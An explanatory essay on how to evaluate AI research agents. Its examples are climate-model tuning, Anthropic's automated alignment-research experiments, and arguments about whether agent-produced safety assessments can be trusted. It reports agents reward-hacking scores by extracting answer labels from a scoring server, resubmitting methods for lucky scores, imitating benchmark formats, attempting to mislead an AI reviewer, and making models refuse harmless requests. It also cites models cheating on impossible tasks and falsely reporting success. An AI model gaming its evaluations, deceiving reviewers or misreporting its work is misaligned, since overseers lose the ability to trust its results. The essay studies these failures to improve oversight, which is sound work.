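Weak evidence is acceptable for this use because the experiment will test the finding. But no experiment will test the schedules the agent rejected, so the laboratory should try a few of those as well. Otherwise, it may never discover that the agent is discarding good ones.

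Publishing the finding requires more evidence, because the authors do not know what readers will use it for. *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) argues that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good way to evaluate data when different people produce and use the data. The authors cannot test the schedule for every possible use, but they can state exactly which batteries and temperatures the data cover. Referees would need the code, the data and a log of every attempt to know whether the agent tried one schedule or forty. They should also ask for an independent analysis and a search for earlier work. The paper does not need to show that the schedule works in winter, as long as it states that the data include no temperatures below 20 degrees.

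A carmaker that wants to install the schedule in 100,000 cars needs to know how it performs in winter. Suppose a battery must keep at least 80 percent of its capacity after 1,000 charges. Within the tested range, the estimate is 89 percent, give or take 3, so M/U is 9/3, or 3. At −10 degrees, a simulation predicts 84 percent, give or take 8, so M/U falls to 4/8, or 0.5. Running the simulation more often would not help much, because the main doubt is whether it represents cold batteries correctly. The carmaker could test real batteries in the cold, or have the software use the new schedule only between 20 and 30 degrees.

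If the finding is wrong, every car with the new charging schedule could be affected at once. The carmaker can limit the damage by starting with a few hundred cars and keeping the old schedule available. But a month-long trial will not reveal wear that takes 1,000 charges to appear, so the carmaker also needs laboratory tests that charge batteries day and night.

These tests reduce how much the decision depends on the agent. On NASA's scale, an agent's analysis should meet the full standard if it is the only evidence for a decision with significant consequences. Once the carmaker has ample data from real batteries in real driving conditions, the analysis has little influence on the decision, so the carmaker can accept weaker evidence that it is correct.

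## When the researcher under test optimises for the test

A research agent told to raise a score will search for ways to raise it, and it may find one that does not achieve what people wanted the score to measure. A battery simulation may also be wrong, but it computes the same charging curve whether or not anyone compares it with a measurement. Its builders can adjust the program until it passes that comparison, which is a long-standing, milder version of the same problem.

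### Tuning a climate model to a known record

Climate modellers call such adjustment tuning. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) defines it as choosing values for a model's uncertain settings so that its output comes acceptably close to selected observations. Modellers can hardly avoid tuning, because small errors in a model's energy balance matter. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre, but scientists know this figure only to within several watts, and a change of one watt typically shifts a model's global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 degrees Celsius. In a 2014 survey of 23 modelling centres, 22 said they adjusted settings to get properties they wanted.

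The climate modelling centres disagreed about whether to tune their models to twentieth-century warming. It was a very important or decisive target for 35 percent of them, while 30 percent would not consider it at all during development. Some modellers want to keep the temperature record as an independent test, and others think it is too valuable to leave out of tuning.

A good match with past warming is weaker evidence if modellers tuned for it, because two errors can cancel. To a rough approximation, warming equals F / R. F is the extra energy the planet receives, in watts per square metre, and R is the number of watts per square metre that it passes to space and the deep ocean for each degree of warming. Greenhouse gases raise F, while aerosols, tiny particles from pollution and other sources, lower it by an uncertain amount. Suppose two models treat greenhouse gases identically but differ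 in the other two values:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases today | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Aerosols | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| R | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Warming so far | 0.85 degrees | 0.87 degrees |
| Warming once greenhouse gases reach 6.0 | 2.6 degrees | 3.2 degrees |

Both models match the past about equally well, but their predictions differ by 0.6 degrees because greenhouse gases increasingly outweigh aerosols.

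The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology openly tuned its climate model to match the historical temperature record. In 2013 its modellers corrected several programming errors and found that the new model's climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, had risen to about 7 degrees. This was twice the sensitivity of the previous version, which already warmed more than the real climate. *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) describes how the team then aimed for about 3 degrees. The most effective change was to make shallow clouds mix more with the surrounding air. The finished model had a sensitivity of about 2.8 degrees and matched past warming very well.

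Mauritsen and Roeckner do not treat this match as a purely empirical result, because the team knew the desired answer in advance. But the timing of the warming can still rule out some combinations of sensitivity and aerosol cooling that fit the total. They found that a model with high sensitivity and strong aerosol cooling, like Model B, would have been too cold in the second half of the century.

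### When a test is independent of tuning

A test is independent of tuning if its result could not have influenced any choice that shaped the thing under test. Never adjusting a setting to fit the data is not enough. Hourdin and colleagues point out that a climate modeller may stop changing a sensitive setting once the model matches the data well, or choose one representation of clouds over another because it improves the match. Since all climate modellers know roughly how much the planet has warmed, even those who try not to tune to the warming record can't be sure they have succeeded.

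Machine-learning researchers try to keep their tests independent by dividing their data into three sets. A model learns from the training set, its developers use the validation set to choose between versions, and they use the test set once, at the end. If they look at the test score, change the model and test it again, the test set becomes a second validation set.

Choosing the winner by its score also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose an agent tries 150 equally good methods, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 5 points too high on average. Retesting the winner would remove this bias, but only if nobody used the new test to pick the winner.

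### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents optimised a single score for days. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked how to train a strong AI model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for humans who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Success was the share of the performance gap recovered:

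gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

For example, if the weak teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model would reach 80 percent with correct labels, a student that reaches 70 percent has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and recovered 97 percent. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, since they could invent new methods and submit as many attempts as they liked. But that doesn't easily explain such a large difference, and their methods also worked on other tasks.

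*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the study, reports that the best method recovered 94 percent of the gap on judging mathematical answers and 47 percent on judging computer code. The second-best method recovered 75 percent in mathematics but worsened performance on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

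They also tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system. The method estimates which of the teacher's labels are likely to be wrong and corrects them before training. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within random variation. The announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but the research post identifies it as one that had recovered 78 percent of the gap, not the one that reached 97 percent. The researchers suspect that asking the model only to answer A or B did not draw out its preferences well enough. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the agents' methods in general, but it shows that a high score on small models can fail to carry over to a large one.

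### How the agents raised their scores

Wen and colleagues tried to make cheating difficult. They removed the correct labels from the agents' workspace and had the agents send their predictions to a separate server that returned only a score. For the coding task, they also balanced right and wrong answers at each level of difficulty, so that a model could not guess from difficulty alone. The agents still hacked the reward in several ways that none of the researchers had predicted.

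In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. In coding, agents wrote and ran tests on the programs they were supposed to judge. Testing is a sensible way to find out whether a program works, but it defeats an experiment on learning from a weak teacher. Agents also trained models from many random starting points, kept the highest-scoring one and used it to train the next generation.

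In the most inventive hack, agents extracted correct labels from the score. Each question had two possible answers, so an agent could find the correct one by changing its answer to that question alone and seeing whether the score rose. Suppose there are 1,000 questions and a gap of 20 percentage points between the teacher and the best possible student. One more correct answer then raises the share of the gap recovered by half a percentage point. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of, which in this example could add at most 2.5 percentage points. With 1,000 submissions, an agent could extract the entire answer key.

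Anthropic detected and disqualified the hacked entries, but when the researchers patched one weakness, the agents found others. Limiting submissions stopped the hacks only when the limit was as low as about ten across hundreds of hours of work. At more practical limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared. Unlimited scoring had also turned the test set into a validation set, even when agents did not deliberately extract labels. The results on mathematics and code are therefore better evidence than the 97 percent, although the researchers adjusted the methods' settings for those tasks.

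Some shortcuts even passed tests on data from a different source or level of difficulty. For example, the mathematics agents worked with one collection of problems, and a second test used competition problems from 2024 and 2025. The most common answer is probably a good guess in both. New data can expose a shortcut only if they differ in the feature the shortcut exploits, and the testers may not know which feature that is.

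### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

A second Anthropic experiment, from August 2026, used many more safeguards. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in AI models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request).

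For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small model with 2 to 7 billion weights. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the model on three to five public benchmarks. The score on each benchmark was the improvement over the untrained model divided by the largest improvement possible.

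For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further tests worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the originals. These methods also reduced the unwanted behaviour in almost all tests with Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke another into misbehaving.

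The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours per idea. These ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not use scores to revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't present this as a direct comparison of ability. The result is better evidence that agents can produce and test many promising methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 an hour for the people.

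After the runs, an AI monitor read the agents' working records, including their written reasoning, and a second model reviewed the suspicious cases. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4 percent:

- In 26 runs, an agent submitted an unchanged method again in the hope of a luckier score.
- In 10, it created training data that imitated a benchmark's format.
- In 8, it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plan.

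Some runs fell into more than one category. Only one cheating run reached the top three on its leaderboard, by repeating a method that already worked and getting lucky. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from a cheating run. But the 2.4 percent includes only the cheating that the monitors caught. If they missed half of the cases, the true rate was nearly 5 percent.

Resubmitting a method is cheating when the agent keeps only the highest score, but it can be legitimate. Scientists repeat experiments to find out how much a result varies, and an agent that reported the average of five runs would give a more accurate score than a single run.

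### Hiding the test

The simplest safeguard is to keep the test questions away from the agent. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether agents can improve a language model within ten hours. Its rules forbid training on test data and substituting a different model, and an AI judge gives agents that break them the untrained model's score. According to *BAITBENCH* (2026), each agent nevertheless received a file that scored its model on the test set. Some agents trained on that test set, and some downloaded a model someone else had trained.

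Chen and colleagues relied less on rules. They stored the extra benchmark under a separate user account that the agents' programs had no permission to read. Agents also had to submit a trained model instead of a list of answers. This makes the label-extraction trick much harder, because an agent can't easily change a model's answer to one unseen question without also changing others.

An agent that never reads the test questions can still learn about them from its scores. If it sees 150 scores, it can keep whatever happens to raise them. The extra benchmark avoided this problem because the agents received no feedback from it. But the researchers used its scores to decide which of the leading methods to test on larger models and in the Petri audits. For those methods, it therefore served as a validation set, and Petri was the independent test.

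### Using several benchmarks

An agent may improve a model's score on one benchmark by exploiting a quirk of that benchmark. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root. If a method closes 90, 60 and 0 percent of the distance on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 50 percent but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore has to improve the model on every benchmark to score above zero. A method that closes 50 percent on each gets 50 percent under either average.

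The researchers tested this safeguard by removing it. One team of agents optimised only a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team's method closed 71 percent of the distance on that benchmark, but only 2 percent on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −12 percent on a third, where the model got worse. In a larger trial, each of three eight-agent teams optimised a different jailbreak benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but their winning methods made almost no difference, on average, to benchmarks the teams had not seen.

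Several benchmarks can still share a weakness. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on any benchmark that only counts harmful answers, so the researchers also checked whether the trained model refused harmless requests. On one of the three jailbreak benchmarks, the methods that failed this check closed 80 percent of the distance, while those that passed closed 29 percent. Without the check, the agents' best results would have come largely from making the model less useful.

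A long search tends to end close to the limit that a check of this kind sets. In another run, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion weights. The highest-scoring method got 48 but made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The best accepted method scored 21.6, and its refusal rating was right at the limit.

The limit also has to be precise enough to detect damage. In the main experiment, the researchers rejected a method if it significantly reduced the model's general abilities. Even so, scores for following detailed instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check used only 200 prompts, so it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, and smaller but still substantial losses could pass.

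### Writing the method down first

Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, its reasons for expecting it to work and the data it would use. The researchers' system froze this paper before anyone saw a result, so an agent could not invent an explanation afterwards or claim to have predicted a lucky finding.

Freezing the paper does not prevent selection between methods. An agent can write 150 honest descriptions, test all 150 methods and report only the best, so an overseer still needs a log of every attempt.

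*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) measured how much such records help a language model find common faults in the work of AI scientist systems. Given only the finished paper, the model detected data leakage, such as training on test data, with 46 percent accuracy, which is no better than guessing. Its accuracy rose to 80 percent when it also had the logs and code. For selective reporting of the best results, accuracy rose from 54 to 70 percent, but the model still missed a third of the cases. An overseer who receives only a polished paper therefore has little chance of finding these faults.

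### Review by another model

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, an AI reviewer read each method's code before training. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. A second check compared the code with the short paper and rejected the method if they differed in an important way. An agent that edited its code after approval had to apply for approval again.

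This safeguard can catch a forbidden file or an undisclosed step, and it can cover far more code than human reviewers have time to read. But the reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it was likely to miss the same problems they would.

The agents could also argue with the reviewer. One planned to imitate a sycophancy benchmark and noted in its reasoning that it could defend this "as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. The monitors found this plan because the agent had written it down. An agent that did not write down its intentions would have been harder to catch, and the researchers acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

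### Trying the result somewhere else

The strongest safeguard in both experiments was to test a finished method in conditions not used to develop it. Petri provided this test in the main part of Chen and colleagues' study, because its scenarios were new and nobody used the results to choose a method. The researchers also used Petri to check whether a higher benchmark score meant better behaviour. For two failures, they audited four methods from different places on the leaderboard, 100 times each. Petri's scale runs from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer.

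| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. On deception, the winner did no better than the mid-ranked method. The worst method had a slightly positive benchmark score but made the model more deceptive than before training. The benchmarks may have stopped measuring anything useful above the middle, or the small models may have been unable to improve further. The study included too few methods to tell which. In the meantime, an overseer should not read much into differences near the top of such a leaderboard.

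A test is no longer independent once agents start to optimise for it. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version scored 65 percent on a Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so the 65 percent needs confirmation from a different test.

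Trials on larger models can show whether a method depends on quirks of a small one. Chen and colleagues' methods passed such trials, while the method from the earlier experiment gave no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4. These trials cost more than the original tests, so developers can't repeat them for hundreds of candidates. This helps keep the trials independent, because an agent can't optimise for a test that people run only once.

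### Selection for approval

Much research has no numerical score, so people decide whether the work is good. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training agents to win this approval changes which errors remain. Their argument has three premises:

1. Developers train agents to produce research that human judges approve.
2. On some tasks, human judges consistently fail to notice certain kinds of error.
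3. Training removes the errors that judges notice and penalise, but gives agents no reason to avoid the others.

After training, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a batch of papers contains 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers find 90 percent, and 20 subtle ones, of which they find 10 percent. They find 74 errors and miss 26. Training then removes nine tenths of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. In the next batch, reviewers find only about 9 errors, so the work seems eight times better. But they still miss about 19, and 18 of those are subtle.

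In this example, training improves the papers. The danger is that the overseer's confidence in them grows much faster than their quality. The outcome would be worse if some errors made a paper more persuasive, for example by making a weak result look clear, because training would then reinforce those errors. All of this can happen without the agent intending any harm, and an agent that deliberately sabotaged its research would be even harder to catch.

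Human researchers also want approval from referees and employers, and some of their errors survive for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger for agents because developers optimise them for approval more directly. Agents may also make kinds of mistakes that people do not, and reviewers have no practice in finding these. The argument is plausible, but its third premise is a prediction about training. Nobody has yet measured how much the mix of errors changes in real research. The planted-error tests described earlier would be one way to measure this.

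### Do objective scores avoid the problem?

Chen and colleagues reply that their kind of research is comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks determine whether a method works. An agent can't raise a benchmark score by writing a more persuasive paper. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the paper, made the stronger claim that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" determines this. The revised version refers instead to benchmarks that people specified in advance, and it drops "reliably" from the title.

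The revision is an improvement, because fallible people still choose the benchmarks. Before accepting one, the researchers inspected about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's responses. Some benchmarks, like Petri, also rely on an AI model to grade the answers. Agents trained for approval will tend to find a reviewer's blind spots, and agents that optimise for a benchmark will likewise tend to find any flaws in it, as happened when models scored well by refusing harmless requests.

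Scores have advantages over approval. Researchers can fix a benchmark before the work begins, hide its questions and apply it the same way to every method. They can also compare it with a second benchmark that has different weaknesses, which is how Chen and colleagues discovered that optimising a single benchmark did not work. A second group of human reviewers with different blind spots is much harder to find, especially if all the reviewers trained in the same field.

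Optimising only for scores may lead agents to methods that people cannot understand. Wen and colleagues could still follow their agents' ideas and check them in far less time than it would have taken to invent them, but they expect this to change. They suggest training agents to make their work legible. But if human readers judge legibility, the training again rewards human approval, and an agent could learn to write explanations that are easy to follow but leave out the real reason a method works.

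The reply also applies only to research that has a suitable score. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Developers cannot use a benchmark to learn which failures are missing from the list, or how well a better score in a 30-minute experiment predicts the behaviour of a system that will work unsupervised for days. If agents advise on those questions, people will have to judge the advice by whether they find the argument convincing.

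## Whether automated alignment research can support a safety assessment

Before a developer releases a new AI system, somebody has to combine the available studies into a safety assessment, an overall judgement of how likely the system is to be dangerous. Research agents already carry out some of these studies. Several researchers have proposed that agents gradually take over almost all of this work, including the assessment. The overseer would then have to decide whether to release a system based on research that no person had fully checked.

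### Each generation assesses the next

Bowkis and colleagues describe a typical version of this plan. Developers start with agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests. They confirm that these agents are not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal of their own. The agents and human researchers then work together to make the next, more capable generation safe, and estimate the probability that it is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developers release that generation, and it helps to assess its successor. People do less of the research with each generation, and hand over the main responsibility once agents outperform them at every relevant task.

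The plan depends on each generation of agents being only slightly more capable than the last. People may never be able to assess a system far more capable than themselves, but each generation only has to assess the next one.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could produce a safety assessment that is convincing and badly wrong, even if no agent is scheming. They set aside cases where scheming agents sabotage the research, or where the researchers fail to find a method that works and know that they have failed.

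### Why a convincing assessment could be wrong

Their argument has five premises:

1. Researchers cannot directly observe whether an advanced system will act against its developers' intentions, so they have to study proxies.
2. Deciding what the proxies imply is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
3. Some of the resulting errors will survive review.
4. The studies share assumptions and methods, so an assessment that treats them as independent will be overconfident.
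5. No safe trial would expose the mistake before the system could do serious harm.

It follows that developers could release a dangerous system while sincerely believing that they had shown it to be safe.

Suppose researchers train a small model to pursue a hidden goal, and a new test detects the goal nine times out of ten. To use this result in a safety assessment, somebody has to judge how relevant it is to a much larger system that may have acquired a hidden goal without anyone intending it. Experts can disagree about this relevance even when they agree on every measurement.

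Training for approval, described earlier, is one reason to expect agents' errors to be harder to find than human ones. Another is that agents may make mistakes people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. Developers could recognise these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, but they may have no similar way to catch an agent that overstates a finding about alignment.

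In most sciences, later results expose mistakes, as experiments did with the theory of the aether. But a developer who wrongly concludes that a system is safe may release it before later results expose the mistake. Carlsmith similarly argues that engineers can repeat a failed training run, but may not get another chance if the case for a system's safety has a critical flaw.

The argument gives good reason to think such a failure is possible, but it does not establish how likely it is. The likelihood depends on how many errors survive review and how many studies each one affects.

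### Adding up ten favourable studies

Suppose an overseer starts with a 20 percent chance that a system is scheming. Ten studies then look for signs of scheming, and none finds any. Each study is certain to give this favourable result if the system is safe, and has a 50 percent chance of giving it if the system is scheming. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the system is scheming is now

0.2 × L / (0.8 + 0.2 × L)

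where L is the chance that a scheming system passes every study. If the studies err independently, L is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the chance of scheming falls to 0.02 percent.

Suppose all ten studies rely on the same assumption, such as a particular theory of how training shapes a model's behaviour. The assumption has a 10 percent chance of being false, and if it is false, every study will give a favourable result regardless. L is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.101. The chance of scheming rises to 2.5 percent, about a hundred times as high as before, even though each study may have reported its measurements correctly.

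| Favourable studies | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

After the first ten studies, more studies of the same kind are almost useless, and they do not test the assumption. Ten favourable results raise the chance that the assumption is false from 10 to 12 percent, because favourable results are more likely when it is false.

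The problem can grow over several generations. Suppose ten successive systems each have a separate 20 percent chance of scheming, and each passes ten studies that rely on the same assumption. If the assumption were true, about two of the ten systems should have failed. The unbroken run of passes therefore raises the chance that the assumption is false to 51 percent, and the chance that at least one system was scheming is 45 percent. In reality, the risks for successive systems would be related, but an overseer should still ask whether the studies have ever detected a scheming system.

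### Finding the shared assumptions

An overseer who knew about the shared assumption could do this calculation. Some connections are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique for looking inside a model. Others are harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on each other even if no two of them are correlated. For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records each result and whether they match. Knowing one of these three facts doesn't help predict either of the others, but knowing any two determines the third.

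The connections can also change suddenly. If a new system learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had ruled this out would become wrong at the same time. A commenter on the summary by Bowkis and colleagues compares this to the pricing of mortgage investments before 2008. Analysts estimated how often loans would default together using data from a period when house prices only rose, and the estimates were badly wrong once prices fell.

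Engineers have methods for combining evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) finds that the probabilistic part of one leading method, Assurance 2.0, leaves out correlations between claims. Ignoring these correlations can make an assessment too pessimistic. If a safety case needs twenty claims to be true, and each has a 5 percent chance of being false, the doubts add up to 100 percent and leave no confidence. But if all twenty doubts have the same cause, the chance that at least one claim is false may be only 5 percent. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) warns that measurements often share a dataset or an AI model, and leaves the problem of handling this dependence to later work.

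Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian networks as a possible remedy. These diagrams show which uncertainties depend on which others. They can represent a shared assumption, but only after somebody has identified it. The overseer could also ask an agent to select a few key papers, with simpler connections between them. The assessment would then rely on the agent's judgement of which papers matter.

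Where people know the right answers, they can measure the correlation between errors and correct for it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries made up of copies of one AI model. Predictions of the juries' accuracy were typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points when they assumed independent errors, but by less than 1 point when they took the measured correlation into account. Researchers have no such measurement for studies of whether an advanced system is scheming, because nobody knows the right answers.

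Another commenter expects overseers to avoid overconfidence by trusting AI-produced research less, so that millions of AI papers might count only as much as thousands of human ones. The commenter sees wasted effort as the main drawback. Discounting would help if the discount were the right size. In the example above, counting the ten studies as three independent ones gives a 3 percent chance of scheming, which is close to the correct figure. But the same discount would count 100 studies as 30 and give a chance of less than one in four billion, when the correct figure is still 2.4 percent. A fixed discount works badly when studies share an assumption, because the assumption limits how much any number of them can show.

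### Starting with research that experiments can check

Carlsmith also sees evaluation as a central difficulty, but thinks people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely. He would start with the parts that experiments or formal methods can check. He expects these to be about as easy to evaluate as physics or biology, and in some ways easier, because researchers can run experiments on AI models at computer speed and have far better access to a model's internals than neuroscientists have to a brain's.

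Agents could then use this kind of research to improve the methods for checking the rest. For example, developers could withhold recent string theory results from an agent's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use the agent to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find readers who overlook them, and test whether AI assistance helps those readers find them.

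Carlsmith's plan still needs a way to get from questions whose answers people can check to questions whose answers they cannot. It could rely on generalisation, meaning that skills or habits learned on one kind of task carry over to another. If people can evaluate answers to physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train an agent on level 1 and test it on level 2. Good results would be some evidence that training on levels 1 and 2 would also prepare it for level 3.

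Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this evidence is enough. Suppose developers train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. The training can only teach the agent how models behave on those tests, so if the tests do not measure honesty, it may learn the wrong thing. To find out whether the skill carried over to designing tests, the developers would have to judge the agent's new tests, which they could not do reliably before. They would need either a theory that predicts when skills carry over or a better way to judge the new work. Judging an agent's training methods only by test results has a similar limit, because the case for safety then depends on the tests.

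Starting with checkable research is still sensible, because it can produce useful methods and expose some dangers early. Anthropic deliberately chose measurable alignment failures for the experiments described earlier. But checkable research does not remove the need for judgement at the end. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk.

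### Can people recognise good alignment research?

Some critics think the problem starts earlier, because people cannot tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones. If the judges of an essay contest about the dangers of AI always gave the prize to the most reassuring entry, an agent trained on their decisions would learn to write reassuring essays, whether or not they were true. More entries or more training would not help.

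Carlsmith's distinction between kinds of research answers part of this objection. People don't need to recognise a complete solution to alignment to see that an experiment failed. They can also get better at checking an agent's work by improving their own understanding. Another reply is that developers could train agents to imitate how careful researchers change their minds when they see new evidence, without training them on the researchers' current opinions. If this worked, the agents might eventually reach conclusions that people would have reached with much more time. But somebody still has to judge whether an agent is responding to evidence well, and that may be just as difficult.

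A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suspects that alignment research may be harder to automate than research on making AI more capable. Developers can ultimately measure capability by things like revenue, but they have to rely on fallible human judgement to evaluate alignment. If that is right, agents could speed up the development of powerful systems more than the work of making them safe.

### When to hand over

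Joshua Clymer, whose plans helped shape the version that Bowkis and colleagues describe, sets two conditions under which handing over to agents would be safer than keeping people in charge. The agents must be more capable than the people they replace at everything that matters for the task, and at least as trustworthy until they finish it. Developers could test capability by removing a year of safety research from an agent's training data and asking it to rediscover the results. Clymer expects trustworthiness to be harder to establish, because an agent might only pretend to be safe.

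His standard is lower than proof of perfect alignment, because having people approve each decision is also risky. If agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, they do about twenty working years of research in that day, and the people approving their decisions would have little idea what they were approving.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends handing over to agents that are only slightly more capable than the task requires, because more capable agents are harder to check and more likely to scheme. The hope is that these agents will make their successors safer, and that those successors will do the same for theirs. Redwood Research calls this range of starting points the "Basin of Good Deference" and gives such agents a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks if the handover starts well, though this is a personal estimate. According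 to the essay, it is unclear how this process would work or whether it exists.

Another view is that the conditions for safely delegating a task matter more than whether people have verified the agent's alignment. In one version, the conditions are that the agent behaves predictably in unusual cases and that people can find and correct its mistakes. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives mathematical support for treating tasks separately. It finds that being willing to delegate every decision to an agent requires almost complete trust, but that delegating particular kinds of decision can be rational even if the agent's values differ moderately from the overseer's. For example, a laboratory might let an agent choose the next experiment, where a poor choice wastes a week, but not let it decide whether to release its successor.

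This is a useful way to limit how much depends on the agents. But an overseer cannot correct a mistake that nobody detects, so the approach does not answer Bowkis and colleagues' argument when the task is a safety assessment.

Trusting an agent's reports is also separate from letting it make decisions. An overseer may believe everything an agent reports and still want people to decide. A commenter on *Types of handoff to AIs* considers it plausible that people should give up control despite a serious chance that the agents are scheming, if the alternatives are worse. The safety assessment still matters in that case, because the overseer has to compare the risk of giving up control with the risk of waiting.

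### Decomposition and debate

Developers could instead try to make hard research easier to judge. In task decomposition, people or AI systems divide a question into easier ones, answer those and combine the answers. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right.

Suppose a system in a debate reports the result of a computation with about a million steps. Its opponent asks for the state of the computation at the halfway point and says which half contains an error. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after 20 rounds only one step is left, which the judge can check by hand. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that reading very little of a debate can be enough for a judge, even when the question is complex.

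Decomposition requires more work than debate. If each question splits into ten, three levels of splitting produce 1,000 small questions to answer, whereas a debate follows a single branch. But debate depends on an opponent who can find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater could divide an argument into 100 steps, one of them wrong, so that neither side can work out which. An honest opponent who knows that the conclusion is false still can't show the judge where the error is.

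The proposed remedy lets the opponent estimate probabilities. If one step in 100 is wrong and nobody can tell which, the opponent can give each step a 99 percent chance of being right. These estimates imply about one error, so the judge should not trust an argument that needs every step. The guarantees apply only to problems that are stable enough, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates do not change the overall answer. An argument that fails if any step is wrong is not stable, because changing each estimate from 99 to 99.99 percent reduces the expected number of errors from one to 0.01. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee, but for the same class of problems.

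Experiments have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had people choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent. It did not improve when a single AI system argued for one answer. Combining several people's votes, with some votes counting for more than others, raised accuracy from 46 to 65 percent. These are real gains, but the judges were still often wrong, and guessing would score 50 percent.

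AI judges did not consistently benefit from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could have been due to chance. In discussions between copies of the same model, a minority gave up its answer more often when the answer was right than when it was wrong.

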